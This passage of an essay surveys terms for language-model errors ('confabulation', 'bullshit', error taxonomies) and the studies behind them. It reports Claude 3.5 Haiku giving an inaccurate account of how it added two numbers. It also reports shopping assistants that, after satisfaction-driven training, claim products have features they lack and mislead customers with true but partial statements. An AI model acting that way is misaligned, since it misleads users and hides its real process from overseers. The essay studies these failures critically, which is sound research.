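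Clinical confabulations can be consistent with one another. Bortolotti describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage, who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. When someone asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted. Henry's second answer fits his first, but he may have produced it only to defend the first, much as ChatGPT invented factors for a number after denying that it was prime. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* notes that fantastic confabulations, by contrast, often contradict themselves.

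### Whether confabulating can be useful

Bortolotti argues that confabulation has epistemic benefits, meaning that it can help people gain, keep or use information. People who say they chose among identical stockings by brightness acquire a false belief about the stockings. But giving a reason lets them see themselves as competent and consistent, and Bortolotti cites research suggesting that people who see themselves this way persist longer and solve problems better. Giving a reason also starts a conversation in which somebody may correct them. Answering "I don't know" may end the conversation, and answering "I chose it because it was on the right" does little to help people feel competent.

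Bortolotti doesn't claim that these benefits cancel the drawbacks. The argument also depends on a person who can't easily find the true explanation and whose confidence affects what they do next. A false answer from a chatbot might also start a useful discussion, but the person who asked often doesn't know enough to correct it.

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for language models, arguing that a model's false output reflects the same impulse that leads people to turn incomplete information into stories. To test this, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts to recognise stories and used it to score replies from three sets of conversations. The scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more story-like text.

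| Dataset | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies scored higher in all three datasets, but this is weak evidence about language models. People wrote all the FaithDial replies in the comparison, and the truthful ones include generic and uncooperative replies, which are unlikely to resemble stories. HaluEval is the only dataset in which a chatbot wrote all the hallucinated replies, and the difference there is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. ChatGPT also wrote those replies under instructions to produce plausible falsehoods, so they aren't errors in attempts to answer correctly.

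Sui and colleagues also report that more story-like replies belonged to more coherent conversations. The relationship is statistically significant but tiny (pseudo-R² of 0.004), so knowing how story-like a reply is barely helps predict coherence. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether users benefit from such replies.

### The case for the word

A simpler argument for "confabulation" is that it describes the fault better than "hallucination" does. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience, and that there is no evidence that language models have any. Models make things up, which is closer to confabulation, a problem of memory in which existing knowledge, expectations and context all shape what a patient says. The word also implies no intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues concede that it is less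 familiar and less vivid than "hallucination".

Their suggestion that models confabulate because output varies from run to run is less convincing. Model B gives the same wrong year every time, and sampling explains why answers vary but not why a model answers without the necessary information.

They also compare language models to a brain whose left hemisphere runs unchecked after damage to the right, and suggest that human oversight could serve as the right hemisphere. The comparison is helpful to a doctor deciding how to use a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that the two systems fail for the same reason.

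### The case against all three metaphors

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" all fail, even as metaphors. They start from a theory in which a metaphor uses a familiar subject to explain a less familiar one. For instance, calling the mind a machine lets people say they feel rusty. A metaphor can fail because the two subjects are too different, because nobody can say which parts correspond, or because the supposedly familiar subject is itself unclear.

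They argue that the term "hallucination" fails in all three ways, because researchers disagree about what hallucinations are, a chatbot has no conscious experience, and perceiving differs from producing language.

They make three objections to "confabulation":

- The word has too many meanings. Some researchers apply it only to false memories, while others include moral judgements and shopping choices.
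- Restricting it to false memories of events doesn't help, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember.
- People confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

They reject "bullshit" mainly because it presupposes an agenda. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* similarly objects that "confabulation" and "bullshit" presume an agent with some attitude to the truth. Pantsar and Fabry would rather call the output "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or simply "wrong". They think the choice of word matters because metaphors influence what researchers study and some users may take them literally.

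Defenders of "confabulation" can deal with its variety of meanings by choosing one and stating it, and Pantsar and Fabry accept that this would solve that problem. Defenders can also reply that a metaphor needs only some shared features. We can call a mind rusty even though minds and machines are different kinds of system, so the objection that people and chatbots are different kinds of system seems to prove too much.

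The objection about a personal past also rests on only part of the clinical evidence. The earlier patient in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* confabulated unusually often about both general knowledge and personal events. False answers about general knowledge are much closer to what chatbots produce.

Another reply is that people and models may fail in similar ways. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* argues that both rely on expectations when evidence is weak. Its machine example is Whisper, a speech-recognition program that can write words nobody said when the audio is unclear. Other defenders accept that the language is figurative and ask only whether it helps. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) reports that Gunkel and Coghlan defend "hallucinate" and "confabulate" as better metaphors than "bullshit". Osler is inclined to accept several metaphors,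 since each may highlight something different.

These replies show that the metaphor can be apt, but not that it is necessary. Its main advantage over "wrong" is that it implies the false answer will be plausible and typical, and that the model won't express doubt. A writer could say this in plain words without suggesting that a chatbot has memories of its own life.

### How a model says it adds

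The studies of false explanations suggest a closer parallel that doesn't depend on having a personal past. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time, added 36 and 59. They found that it ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

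The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating during training.

This closely resembles the stocking study. The model gave the correct sum but described its own process wrongly, and its description matched what people commonly say about such processes. Checking only the sum would have missed this error. The error is also highly patterned, since anyone who knows how schools teach addition could have predicted it.

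The Anthropic researchers could examine the calculation itself, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the cause from many people's choices. But it is still unclear how the model interpreted the question. It may have described a good way to add 36 and 59 instead of how it had added them, like the person who gives good reasons for choosing stockings when the experimenter wants causes. Asking explicitly about the internal process, and separately about the best method to teach a child, would help to show which question the model had answered. One sum in one model also can't show how common such explanations are, and a model that writes out its working before it answers might use the steps it describes.

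### Opposite meanings in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers define "confabulation" in conflicting ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use it for confident errors that persist through any rewording or change of sampling settings. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah.

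The table applies both definitions to earlier examples. It assumes that no rewording gets the right year from Models A, B or C, and that none of the models ever expresses doubt.

| Error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Says that sotorasib targets G12C (right) six times and G12D (wrong) four times | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Model A gives ten different wrong years | Confabulation | Confabulation |
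| Models B and C always answer 1921 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Model A qualifies under both definitions because Kim and colleagues allow the answer to vary as long as it is always wrong. The definitions give opposite results in the other two rows. A paper that reports success at detecting "confabulations" may therefore have tested its method on errors that another paper would exclude.

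Both definitions have some connection to missing knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* makes the connection explicit for unstable errors, describing confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or conflicting answers. But missing knowledge doesn't always produce conflicting answers. A model may consistently guess "John" for an obscure farmer's name.

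Kim and colleagues' definition is closer to the clinical sense in one way. If the retired office worker has no memory of yesterday, rephrasing the question is unlikely to bring it back. But their definition also covers a model that repeats a misconception from its training text, which is more like a person who learned something false at school than a patient with a damaged memory. Farquhar and colleagues exclude learned misconceptions, which fits the clinical sense better, but their emphasis on arbitrary answers is a worse fit because patients' confabulations usually draw on their habits and real memories.

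Most of the patients' confabulations were plausible because they were typical answers, but neither definition depends on whether the false answer is typical. Comparing a model's answers with typical ones, which helps to identify guesses, would also test for this resemblance to clinical confabulations. Model A's ten dates would resemble them if most English villages opened their libraries between 1903 and 1912, but an opening date of 1750 would not, however often the model repeated it.

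## Bullshit: indifference to truth

Some philosophers think a language model is better compared to a person who doesn't care whether what he says is true than to a confabulating patient, who believes what he says. They call the output "bullshit", a technical term in philosophy since Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986). *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024), the best-known version of this view, argues that the same process produces a model's true and false statements, and that concern for the truth plays no part in it.

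### Liars, bullshitters and unclear writing

In Frankfurt's account, a liar has to pay attention to the truth. Someone who wants to mislead a listener about the year a library opened must have a view about what year it was. A bullshitter needs no such view. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who visits a town and says that its people make it wonderful. The politician doesn't know whether this is true, and doesn't care as long as the audience takes the remark as sincere.

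Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, which shares its title with the paper, quotes Frankfurt on the difference between lying and bullshitting. A liar hides his attempt to make people believe something he thinks is false, while a bullshitter hides that the truth of his statements is "of no central interest to him". Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt thought it was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a liar at least acknowledges the truth by working against it.

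Philosophers disagree about whether a bullshitter has to deceive anyone. Frankfurt wrote that the bullshitter necessarily misrepresents what he is up to, but *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* points out that many later writers, including Stokke and Fallis, drop this condition. One of Frankfurt's own examples doesn't seem to meet it. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She can hardly have meant to deceive him about how much she knew about such dogs.

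In 2002 the philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed a rival notion of bullshit that concerns the text rather than the speaker's state of mind. In Cohen's sense, bullshit is unclear writing that nobody could make clear. Cohen associated it with French Marxists, who may have been sincere. Frankfurt conceded that such writing is also bullshit.

The two notions classify most model errors differently. "Kalai was born on 3 July" is false but clear, so it can't be bullshit in Cohen's sense, however the model arrived at it. A polished but meaningless paragraph could be bullshit in his sense even if its writer cared deeply about the truth. Cohen's notion is therefore of little use for classifying errors that a marker can check, such as wrong dates and invented packages.

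### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

Hicks and colleagues build on Frankfurt's notion. Their argument has four premises:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. No intention to deceive is necessary.
2. ChatGPT produces utterances in the relevant sense. A rock doesn't care about the truth either, and nobody calls it a bullshitter, but a rock doesn't write meaningful sentences that look like statements of fact.
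3. Developers design language models to produce likely, convincing text, not to represent the world.
4. A model therefore has no intention of conveying truths. If it has no intentions at all, this is trivial. If it has some, they are to produce convincing text.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater conclude that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which, unlike "hard" bullshit, involves no attempt to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims. Humphries says in the recording *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that the difference comes down to intentions or the lack of them.

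The case for hard bullshit needs further assumptions, and Hicks and colleagues present it more cautiously. They compare training to artificial selection, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a system something like intentions. On that view, ChatGPT would intend to pass for an ordinary conversational partner with beliefs and aims of its own. They also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which attributes beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Even if the model has no intentions, its users do, such as a student who submits a ChatGPT essay and wants the marker to think that an attentive person wrote it.

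Hicks and colleagues count a model's true output as bullshit too. On their view, a correct statement that Paris is the capital of France is as much bullshit as an invented court case. They accept that a model will be right more often than chance, because true sentences are common in what people write. But human bullshitters are often right as well, since some truth makes bullshit more convincing. Hicks and colleagues reject "hallucination" and "confabulation" partly because both words suggest that something unusual happens when the output is false.

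### Whether something without a mind can be indifferent

Fisher doubts that a mindless model produces utterances in the sense the argument needs. Wind in the trees may make the sound "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet, because it intends nothing. If a language model has no intentions either, it isn't a speaker and says nothing whose truth it could be indifferent to. Indifference may also be an attitude, not just the absence of concern.

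David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) make a related objection, which Wyatt summarises in the conference talk *Output first*. A human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, while it is very doubtful that a model could care about anything. A broken thermometer can mislead people without being indifferent to the truth in the way a careless witness is.

Tigard (2025) also argues in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* that recent accounts conclude too quickly that models are bullshitting. According to a summary on a blog that reprinted the abstract, Tigard's reason is that models lack the intentions and aims Frankfurt attributed to bullshitters.

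Hicks and colleagues anticipated some of this. They say that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth, and that people can treat a chatbot's sentences as meaningful whether or not it intends to communicate. This answers the objection about minds, but "indifference" then means little more than that nothing in the system takes account of the truth.

Fisher accepts that meaning and defines a model's "mindless bullshitting" as answering a request for facts without first assessing whether the answer is true. By this definition, whether a model bullshits depends on how its developers have built it. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT set it in the summer of 1992 and added photographers and a good-natured smile. A month later, it answered the same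 question by saying there was no record of the event. The change illustrates Fisher's main claim, that models can bullshit but don't have to. It doesn't show that ChatGPT had started to check its answers, because other users could still get false accounts.

The check doesn't have to succeed. Suppose a model looks up the Harrow Fen library, finds the website that wrongly credits Carnegie and repeats the claim. Its answer is false but isn't bullshit by Fisher's definition, just as a person who trusts a bad source isn't bullshitting. The same answer would be bullshit if the model had given it without checking anything.

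Hicks and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model connected to a database writes its queries the way it writes everything else and uses the results to make its reply more convincing. Fisher's view seems better, because if a different figure in the database would have led to a different reply, the reply depends on the figure, whatever the model's developers trained it to do.

### Whether true answers are bullshit

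Gunkel and Coghlan also object that an account of bullshit should count only some of a model's output as bullshit. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit but not the review, while Hicks and colleagues have to call both bullshit.

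Gunkel and Coghlan would reserve the word "bullshit" for output with faults such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic or false profundity. Like Cohen, they define it by features of the text.

Wyatt turns this idea into a definition: an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. The definition simplifies one by the philosopher Florian Cova, who describes a tourist ordering "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and getting sardines in oil. The name doesn't help the tourist decide what to eat, even though it corresponds to what is in the dish and an experienced diner might guess the contents from it.

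Wyatt calls a model a bullshitter only relative to a context. Suppose a model has learned only from medical articles and always answers, even when it has no information. It will produce bullshit if someone asks when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born, but it may still answer medical questions well.

These definitions fit ordinary usage better, but they drop the claim about how errors arise, which made the label interesting. A careful historian who gives the wrong year after an honest mistake hasn't furthered the inquiry either, so the answer is bullshit by Wyatt's definition. The wrong years from Models A, B and C would all count too, although the three models go wrong in different ways. Hicks and colleagues at least make a claim about how the errors arise, and evidence could support or undermine it.

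### Whether the word helps

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, holds that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan don't fully answer the argument on its own terms. This criticism seems fair at least for the proposal to start from the text, since redefining bullshit doesn't show that any premise is false. Routledge argues that the original critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims.

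Routledge also argues that calling the output bullshit does harm in education because it undermines efforts to reduce the risks of AI use, obscures what students could gain from the technology, and conflicts with current views on good teaching. In the opinion piece *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge asks for memorable concepts that target specific kinds of faulty output instead of "blanket moral judgements".

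A word can be accurate even if it has bad effects, so this objection doesn't refute the claim that models are indifferent to truth. But it has some force against Hicks and colleagues' further claim that the word is useful. A teacher who calls everything a chatbot writes bullshit gives students a good reason to check it, but doesn't help them decide what to check first.

### Whether predicting text amounts to indifference

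The premise that matters most for classifying errors is that developers design models to be convincing and not to be right. Whether this is true depends partly on what gives a designed object its function, and Routledge draws on two theories. On Larry Wright's theory, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart's function is to pump blood, for example, because that effect, unlike the noise it makes, explains why hearts exist. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas connect an artefact's function to plans for its use. If developers release one version of a chatbot because it answers more questions correctly, then answering correctly is plausibly part of its function on Wright's theory. If they offer it to people for looking up facts, the same is plausible on Houkes and Vermaas's theory.

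Pretraining is the best support for the premise that language models are indifferent to truth, because it rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true. But the trained network may still take account of truth, since a system can learn to track what is true because doing so helps it predict text.

Earlier results on whether models are indifferent to truth are mixed. Larger versions of GPT-3 repeated popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones, as one would expect if they were indifferent. But GPT-4 correctly decoded some ciphers whose solutions were unlikely strings of words, which a system that produced only plausible-sounding text would almost never have done. Hicks and colleagues could reply that the correct solution is also the most likely text to follow a cipher puzzle. That may be so, but a model can predict that text only by working out the right answer.

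Post-training weakens the premise further. When a program checks a model's answer to a mathematics problem, a fluent solution with the wrong result gets no reward. Gunkel and Coghlan point out that models trained this way appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

However, this reward covers only questions with checkable answers, which may not include questions about the history of village libraries. It also goes to answers that match the answer key, even where the key is wrong, and it can encourage guessing if wrong answers are penalized no more than abstaining. Other parts of post-training reward whatever people prefer, which may be a confident or flattering falsehood. The same chatbot can therefore have been rewarded for truth in some of its training and for pleasing people in other parts.

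Evidence that a model internally represents some statements as true, and that this affects what it writes, would also bear on the premise. Probes can often separate true statements from false ones, though they may detect something that only coincides with truth. Behaviour provides more evidence. GPT-4 later recognised most of the false claims it had made to justify earlier answers, so it could tell that those claims were false, but this ability hadn't stopped it from writing them. But in the tests with stated penalties for wrong answers, models abstained more as the penalties rose, so information about which answers were doubtful did affect what they wrote.

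These results suggest that indifference is a matter of degree. A model may be able to classify a statement as false and still assert it, and its training could affect how often this happens.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this gap. They record two numbers for each statement. The model's "belief", p, is the probability it gives to the statement being true when they ask about it in a multiple-choice question. Its claim, y, is 1 if its reply to a user presents the statement as true and 0 if the reply presents it as false. The Bullshit Index (BI) is

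BI = 1 − |r|

r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it presents as true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it presents as false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it presents as true. The correlation between belief and claim is r. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the beliefs, and an index of 1 means that the two are uncorrelated.

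An invented example shows how the index scores different speakers. Customers ask four shop assistants whether each of four televisions has a certain feature. Each assistant gives the televisions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having it.

| Assistant | Answers | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lying | No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
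| Says yes to everything | Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined |

The honest and lying assistants have the same index because their beliefs determine their answers, which matches Frankfurt's comparison of liars and bullshitters. They differ in the sign of r. An honest mistake also leaves the index low, because an assistant can faithfully report a false belief. One weakness of the index is that it is undefined for the assistant in the last row, a textbook bullshitter who says yes to everything, because a correlation requires some variation in the answers.

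### What training for satisfaction changed

Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The customer wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices of three products. In the prompt, the researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left this information out. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

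| Model | Feature present | Not mentioned | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, before | 76.5% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama-2-7b, after | 94.5% | 79.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3-8b, before | 87.5% | 20.9% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3-8b, after | 97.8% | 84.5% | 67.9% |

An assistant that was completely indifferent to the facts would make the claim equally often in all three columns. Neither model did this, even after the training. But in Llama-3-8b the difference between the "present" and "absent" columns shrank from about 76 percentage points to 30. On the original version of the shopping test, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

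This is good evidence that rewarding a model for pleasing people can make its claims less sensitive to facts available to it. It is also evidence that text prediction doesn't explain all such indifference, because the same models' claims followed the facts much more closely before the feedback training. The type of feedback also seems to matter. On the project's web page, Liang and colleagues report that misalignment fell drastically in related work when the feedback came after a simulation of the outcome of the customer's choice.

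The results are less informative about belief. The experiment measured belief as the probability of the first token in a multiple-choice answer, which is another model output rather than a direct reading of what the model represents. If that probability is a poor measure, the correlation will be low and the index high even for a model that reports its beliefs faithfully. The prompt also supplied the facts, so the experiment tested faithfulness to those facts rather than concern for the truth about the world.

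A second set of results is weaker. GPT-4o-mini had an index of 0.952 and GPT-4o had one of 0.987 in scenarios where an assistant recommended something with a known flaw, such as a risky investment fund. Liang and colleagues used only scenarios with unfavourable information, so the index would have been undefined for a model that always disclosed the flaw. The reported correlations, −0.48 and −0.13, also don't match the indices, since the formula would give 0.52 and 0.87.

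### Misleading without saying anything false

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading text: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers ("weasel words"), unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead. An assistant palters if it says a fund has had strong returns but leaves out the high risk. All four became more common in the shopping test after the feedback training.

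In one case a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before the training, Llama-2-7b replied that the screen type of two of the sets wasn't specified. Afterwards, it suggested that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

Paltering did the most damage, according to Liang and colleagues' estimates of how much each kind of text reduced the value customers got from their choices. For paltering, the estimated loss rose from 0.49 to 0.89 after the training, while for unverified claims it stayed just over 0.5. A count of false statements would not include paltering, so a model could become more misleading without making more factuality errors.

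People find these categories hard to apply. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was between 0.03 and 0.18. The counts come from another language model, which matched the majority human judgment 70 to 90 percent of the time. The counts are more useful for comparing models before and after training than as absolute rates.

### Patterned errors and sensitivity to truth

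Hicks and colleagues say that "bullshit" is a better word for predicting what models do. The word implies that errors should follow a motive rather than be random. Frankfurt wrote that a bullshitter's speech isn't "anarchically impulsive", because a motive guides it, though the motive has nothing to do with how things are.

The shopping assistants' errors ran mostly in one direction. After the feedback training, Llama-3-8b claimed a product had a feature it lacked 67.9 percent of the time but denied a real one only 1.2 percent of the time. Incentives also affected larger models' claims. When Liang and colleagues told these models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims rose by about 26 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and 27 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

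If the only aim is plausible text, wrong answers should resemble what people usually write. Model A's library dates fit this, since it always gives a year that is typical of English villages. Unstable errors are also compatible with indifference, because many dates may sound equally plausible. So neither a pattern in a model's errors nor variation in its answers refutes the claim that it is bullshitting.

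Integration is slightly more informative. A writer who only wants to convince has to avoid contradictions that the reader could notice, so their statements should agree within one conversation but need not agree with what they tell someone else. Model C gives 1921 and a matching centenary in separate conversations. This is only weak evidence against indifference, because both dates could come from the same page of training text.

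A direct test is to change the truth while keeping everything else that makes an answer sound good. The shopping experiment did this by changing one fact in the prompt. For facts from training, a tester could ask when many similar villages opened their libraries and check whether the model is right more often than it would be by giving typical years. Model A fails this test because it names a year from 1903 to 1912 whatever the truth is. Models B and C get some villages right. If they do so more often than typical years would allow, their answers depend on the facts to some extent, even though both are wrong about Harrow Fen. Model A is therefore the best candidate for a bullshitter among the three.

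Hicks and colleagues might object that this shows only that B and C follow the training text, which happens to be right about some villages. But people also learn most dates from texts, and repeating a date from a generally reliable book isn't bullshitting. The objection is stronger when a model repeats a wrong answer from a popular text even though it could work out the right one from other things it has learned, because it is then following the text rather than the truth.

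*When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”*, a post by a researcher who defends calling some output "bullshit-like", looks for other signs, such as whether a model asks a clarifying question or changes its answer after a correction. Changing an answer is an ambiguous sign, because models also abandon correct answers when other speakers favour a wrong one. A model that accepts every correction is responding to the person, not the facts. A tester could check for this by offering the model both true and false corrections and comparing how often it accepts each.

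## Classifying errors by cause: missing knowledge, failed use of knowledge and false belief

Calling a false answer a guess, a confabulation or bullshit is partly a claim about what caused it. Researchers have classified human errors by cause for decades. They now do the same for language models, mostly by asking whether the model could have given the right answer.

### Two older schemes

In *The Significance of Learner's Errors* (1967), the linguist Pit Corder used the word "mistakes" for the chance slips that any speaker makes when tired or distracted. He reserved "error" for what a language learner gets wrong systematically, because a teacher can use such errors to tell what the learner knows so far. A child who says "goed", for example, has worked out how English usually forms the past tense and applied the rule to an irregular verb.

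To apply Corder's scheme to a model, a tester has to separate what the model has learned from what it happens to write on one occasion. Comparing the sampled answer with the most probable one seems to do this, but only for a single prompt, because a different wording may make a different answer the most probable. If the most probable date for the Harrow Fen library is the correct one, 1934, and the model samples 1943, the wrong date is a slip. If the most probable answer is 1921, it is an error in Corder's sense. Corder also noted that speakers can usually correct their own slips at once, but that test is of little use for models, which change right answers as well as wrong ones when someone objects.

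The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), compared what people do with what they intend. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when someone means to put the milk in the fridge but puts it in a cupboard. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to put the milk away. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan correctly but the plan is bad, because they applied the wrong rule or didn't know enough. Reason therefore uses "mistake" to mean a faulty judgement, which is nearly the opposite of Corder's use of the word for an accident.

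Reason's scheme compares an action with the intention behind it. When a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning can play a similar role to the intention. If the reasoning arrives at 1934 but the final answer is 1943, the model made an error in execution. A one-word answer includes no reasoning to compare it with, so researchers have instead compared it with the same model's answers in other circumstances.

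### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three small open models each question six times, after three worked examples. If all six answers were wrong, they concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. If all six were right, they asked again with a changed prompt and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

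The mildest change was an instruction to be accurate. Another prompt described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only half marks on a hard test, and contained deliberate typing errors. The harshest put three other questions with wrong answers before the real question. Across all the prompts, the models wrongly answered 4 to 24 percent of the questions they had answered correctly before. Even with the instruction to be accurate, they got 4 to 12 percent of these questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" under that instruction. The changed prompts also gave the model fewer correct worked examples, which may account for some of the errors.

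Simhi and colleagues tried to correct both kinds of error by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for entirely factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text". Depending on the model and prompt, this corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but never more than 3.2 percent of the errors from ignorance. Part of the gap comes from how they chose the questions. The model had answered the first group of questions correctly in all six attempts and the second group in none, so almost any change of prompt would have corrected more errors in the first group.

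The follow-up paper *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used a check that doesn't rely on prompting. The check was steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity while it runs. The pattern was the average activity during right answers minus the average during wrong ones. Steering adds no facts, so in principle it can help only if the network already stores the answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors made despite knowledge and 5 to 7 percent of the errors from ignorance. The rate for errors from ignorance should have been close to zero. Either six attempts are too few to detect some stored facts, or some of the corrected answers were lucky.

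Models also differ in which questions they get wrong despite knowing the answer. *HACK* compared pairs of models and found that the sets of trivia questions they could answer overlapped by about 0.82, where 1 means identical sets. Their errors on questions that both could answer overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16. Two models that each missed a random tenth of those questions would score about 0.05, so the overlap is probably not accidental. Because the overlap is small, a second model is more useful for catching these errors than for catching popular misconceptions, which many models share.

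### Confident errors despite knowledge

These errors can't all have happened because the model was unsure between two answers and the new prompt changed which one it gave. In *HACK*, between 9 and 43 percent of the errors made despite knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. *HACK* measures certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most probable one, and semantic entropy. It sets the threshold for high certainty at the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

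*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these confident errors were noise by comparing two prompts, the Alice and Bob story and a child's request for help with a school project. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors overlapped by 27 percent, compared with 4 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. Certain questions are therefore prone to confident errors, so the errors are patterned to some extent. But most confident errors under one prompt didn't recur as confident errors under the other.

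Post-training seems to make models more confident in their wrong answers. The base version of Mistral assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its wrong answers, and the version trained to follow instructions assigned at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its own. Methods that flag uncertain answers missed many of these errors.

### A missing class for false beliefs

Sorting errors by whether the model has the right answer does not separate models that have learned a wrong answer from those that have learned none. *HACK* labels any confident error without knowledge an "uninformed guess", whether the model made the answer up or memorised a falsehood. In the Harrow Fen example, none of the three models ever produces the right answer, 1934, so all three would count as lacking knowledge, although only Model C uses 1921 consistently in other answers.

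Simhi and colleagues exclude cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer and treats it as true. That is reasonable in a study of errors despite knowledge, but a scheme meant to cover all errors needs at least three causes: the model lacks the fact, has the fact but doesn't use it, or has a false version of it. Repeating the same question can't distinguish a missing fact from a false one. Asking related questions in new conversations can, because a model that only lacks the date has no particular year for its answer about the centenary to match.

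### The rewording test

Kim and colleagues use a looser test of knowledge, counting a model as knowing an answer if any way of asking the question produces it. When a model gets a question wrong, they vary it with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions about the form of the answer, and five sampling settings, none of which is meant to give a hint. They call the error a semantic illusion if at least one attempt is right, and a confabulation if all of them are confidently wrong. If no attempt is right but at least one admits doubt, they label the result expressed uncertainty and don't count it as a hallucination.

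Few researchers distinguish these causes. In an audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, 35 percent defined the term as a confident error and 40 percent as any factual error. The rest used it for output that was unfaithful to a source or inconsistent with itself. Of the 31 papers that the audit examined further, 14 concluded that fixing at least some errors required outside knowledge or retraining. Most of those 14 hadn't checked whether the errors disappeared when they asked the question differently.

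The researchers who write these papers mostly agree that the distinctions matter. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors before telling them about the labels. Twenty-three said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four had separated them in their own work. When asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations, the most common answer, given by 19, was whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it.

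#### What happens when the model may say "I don't know"

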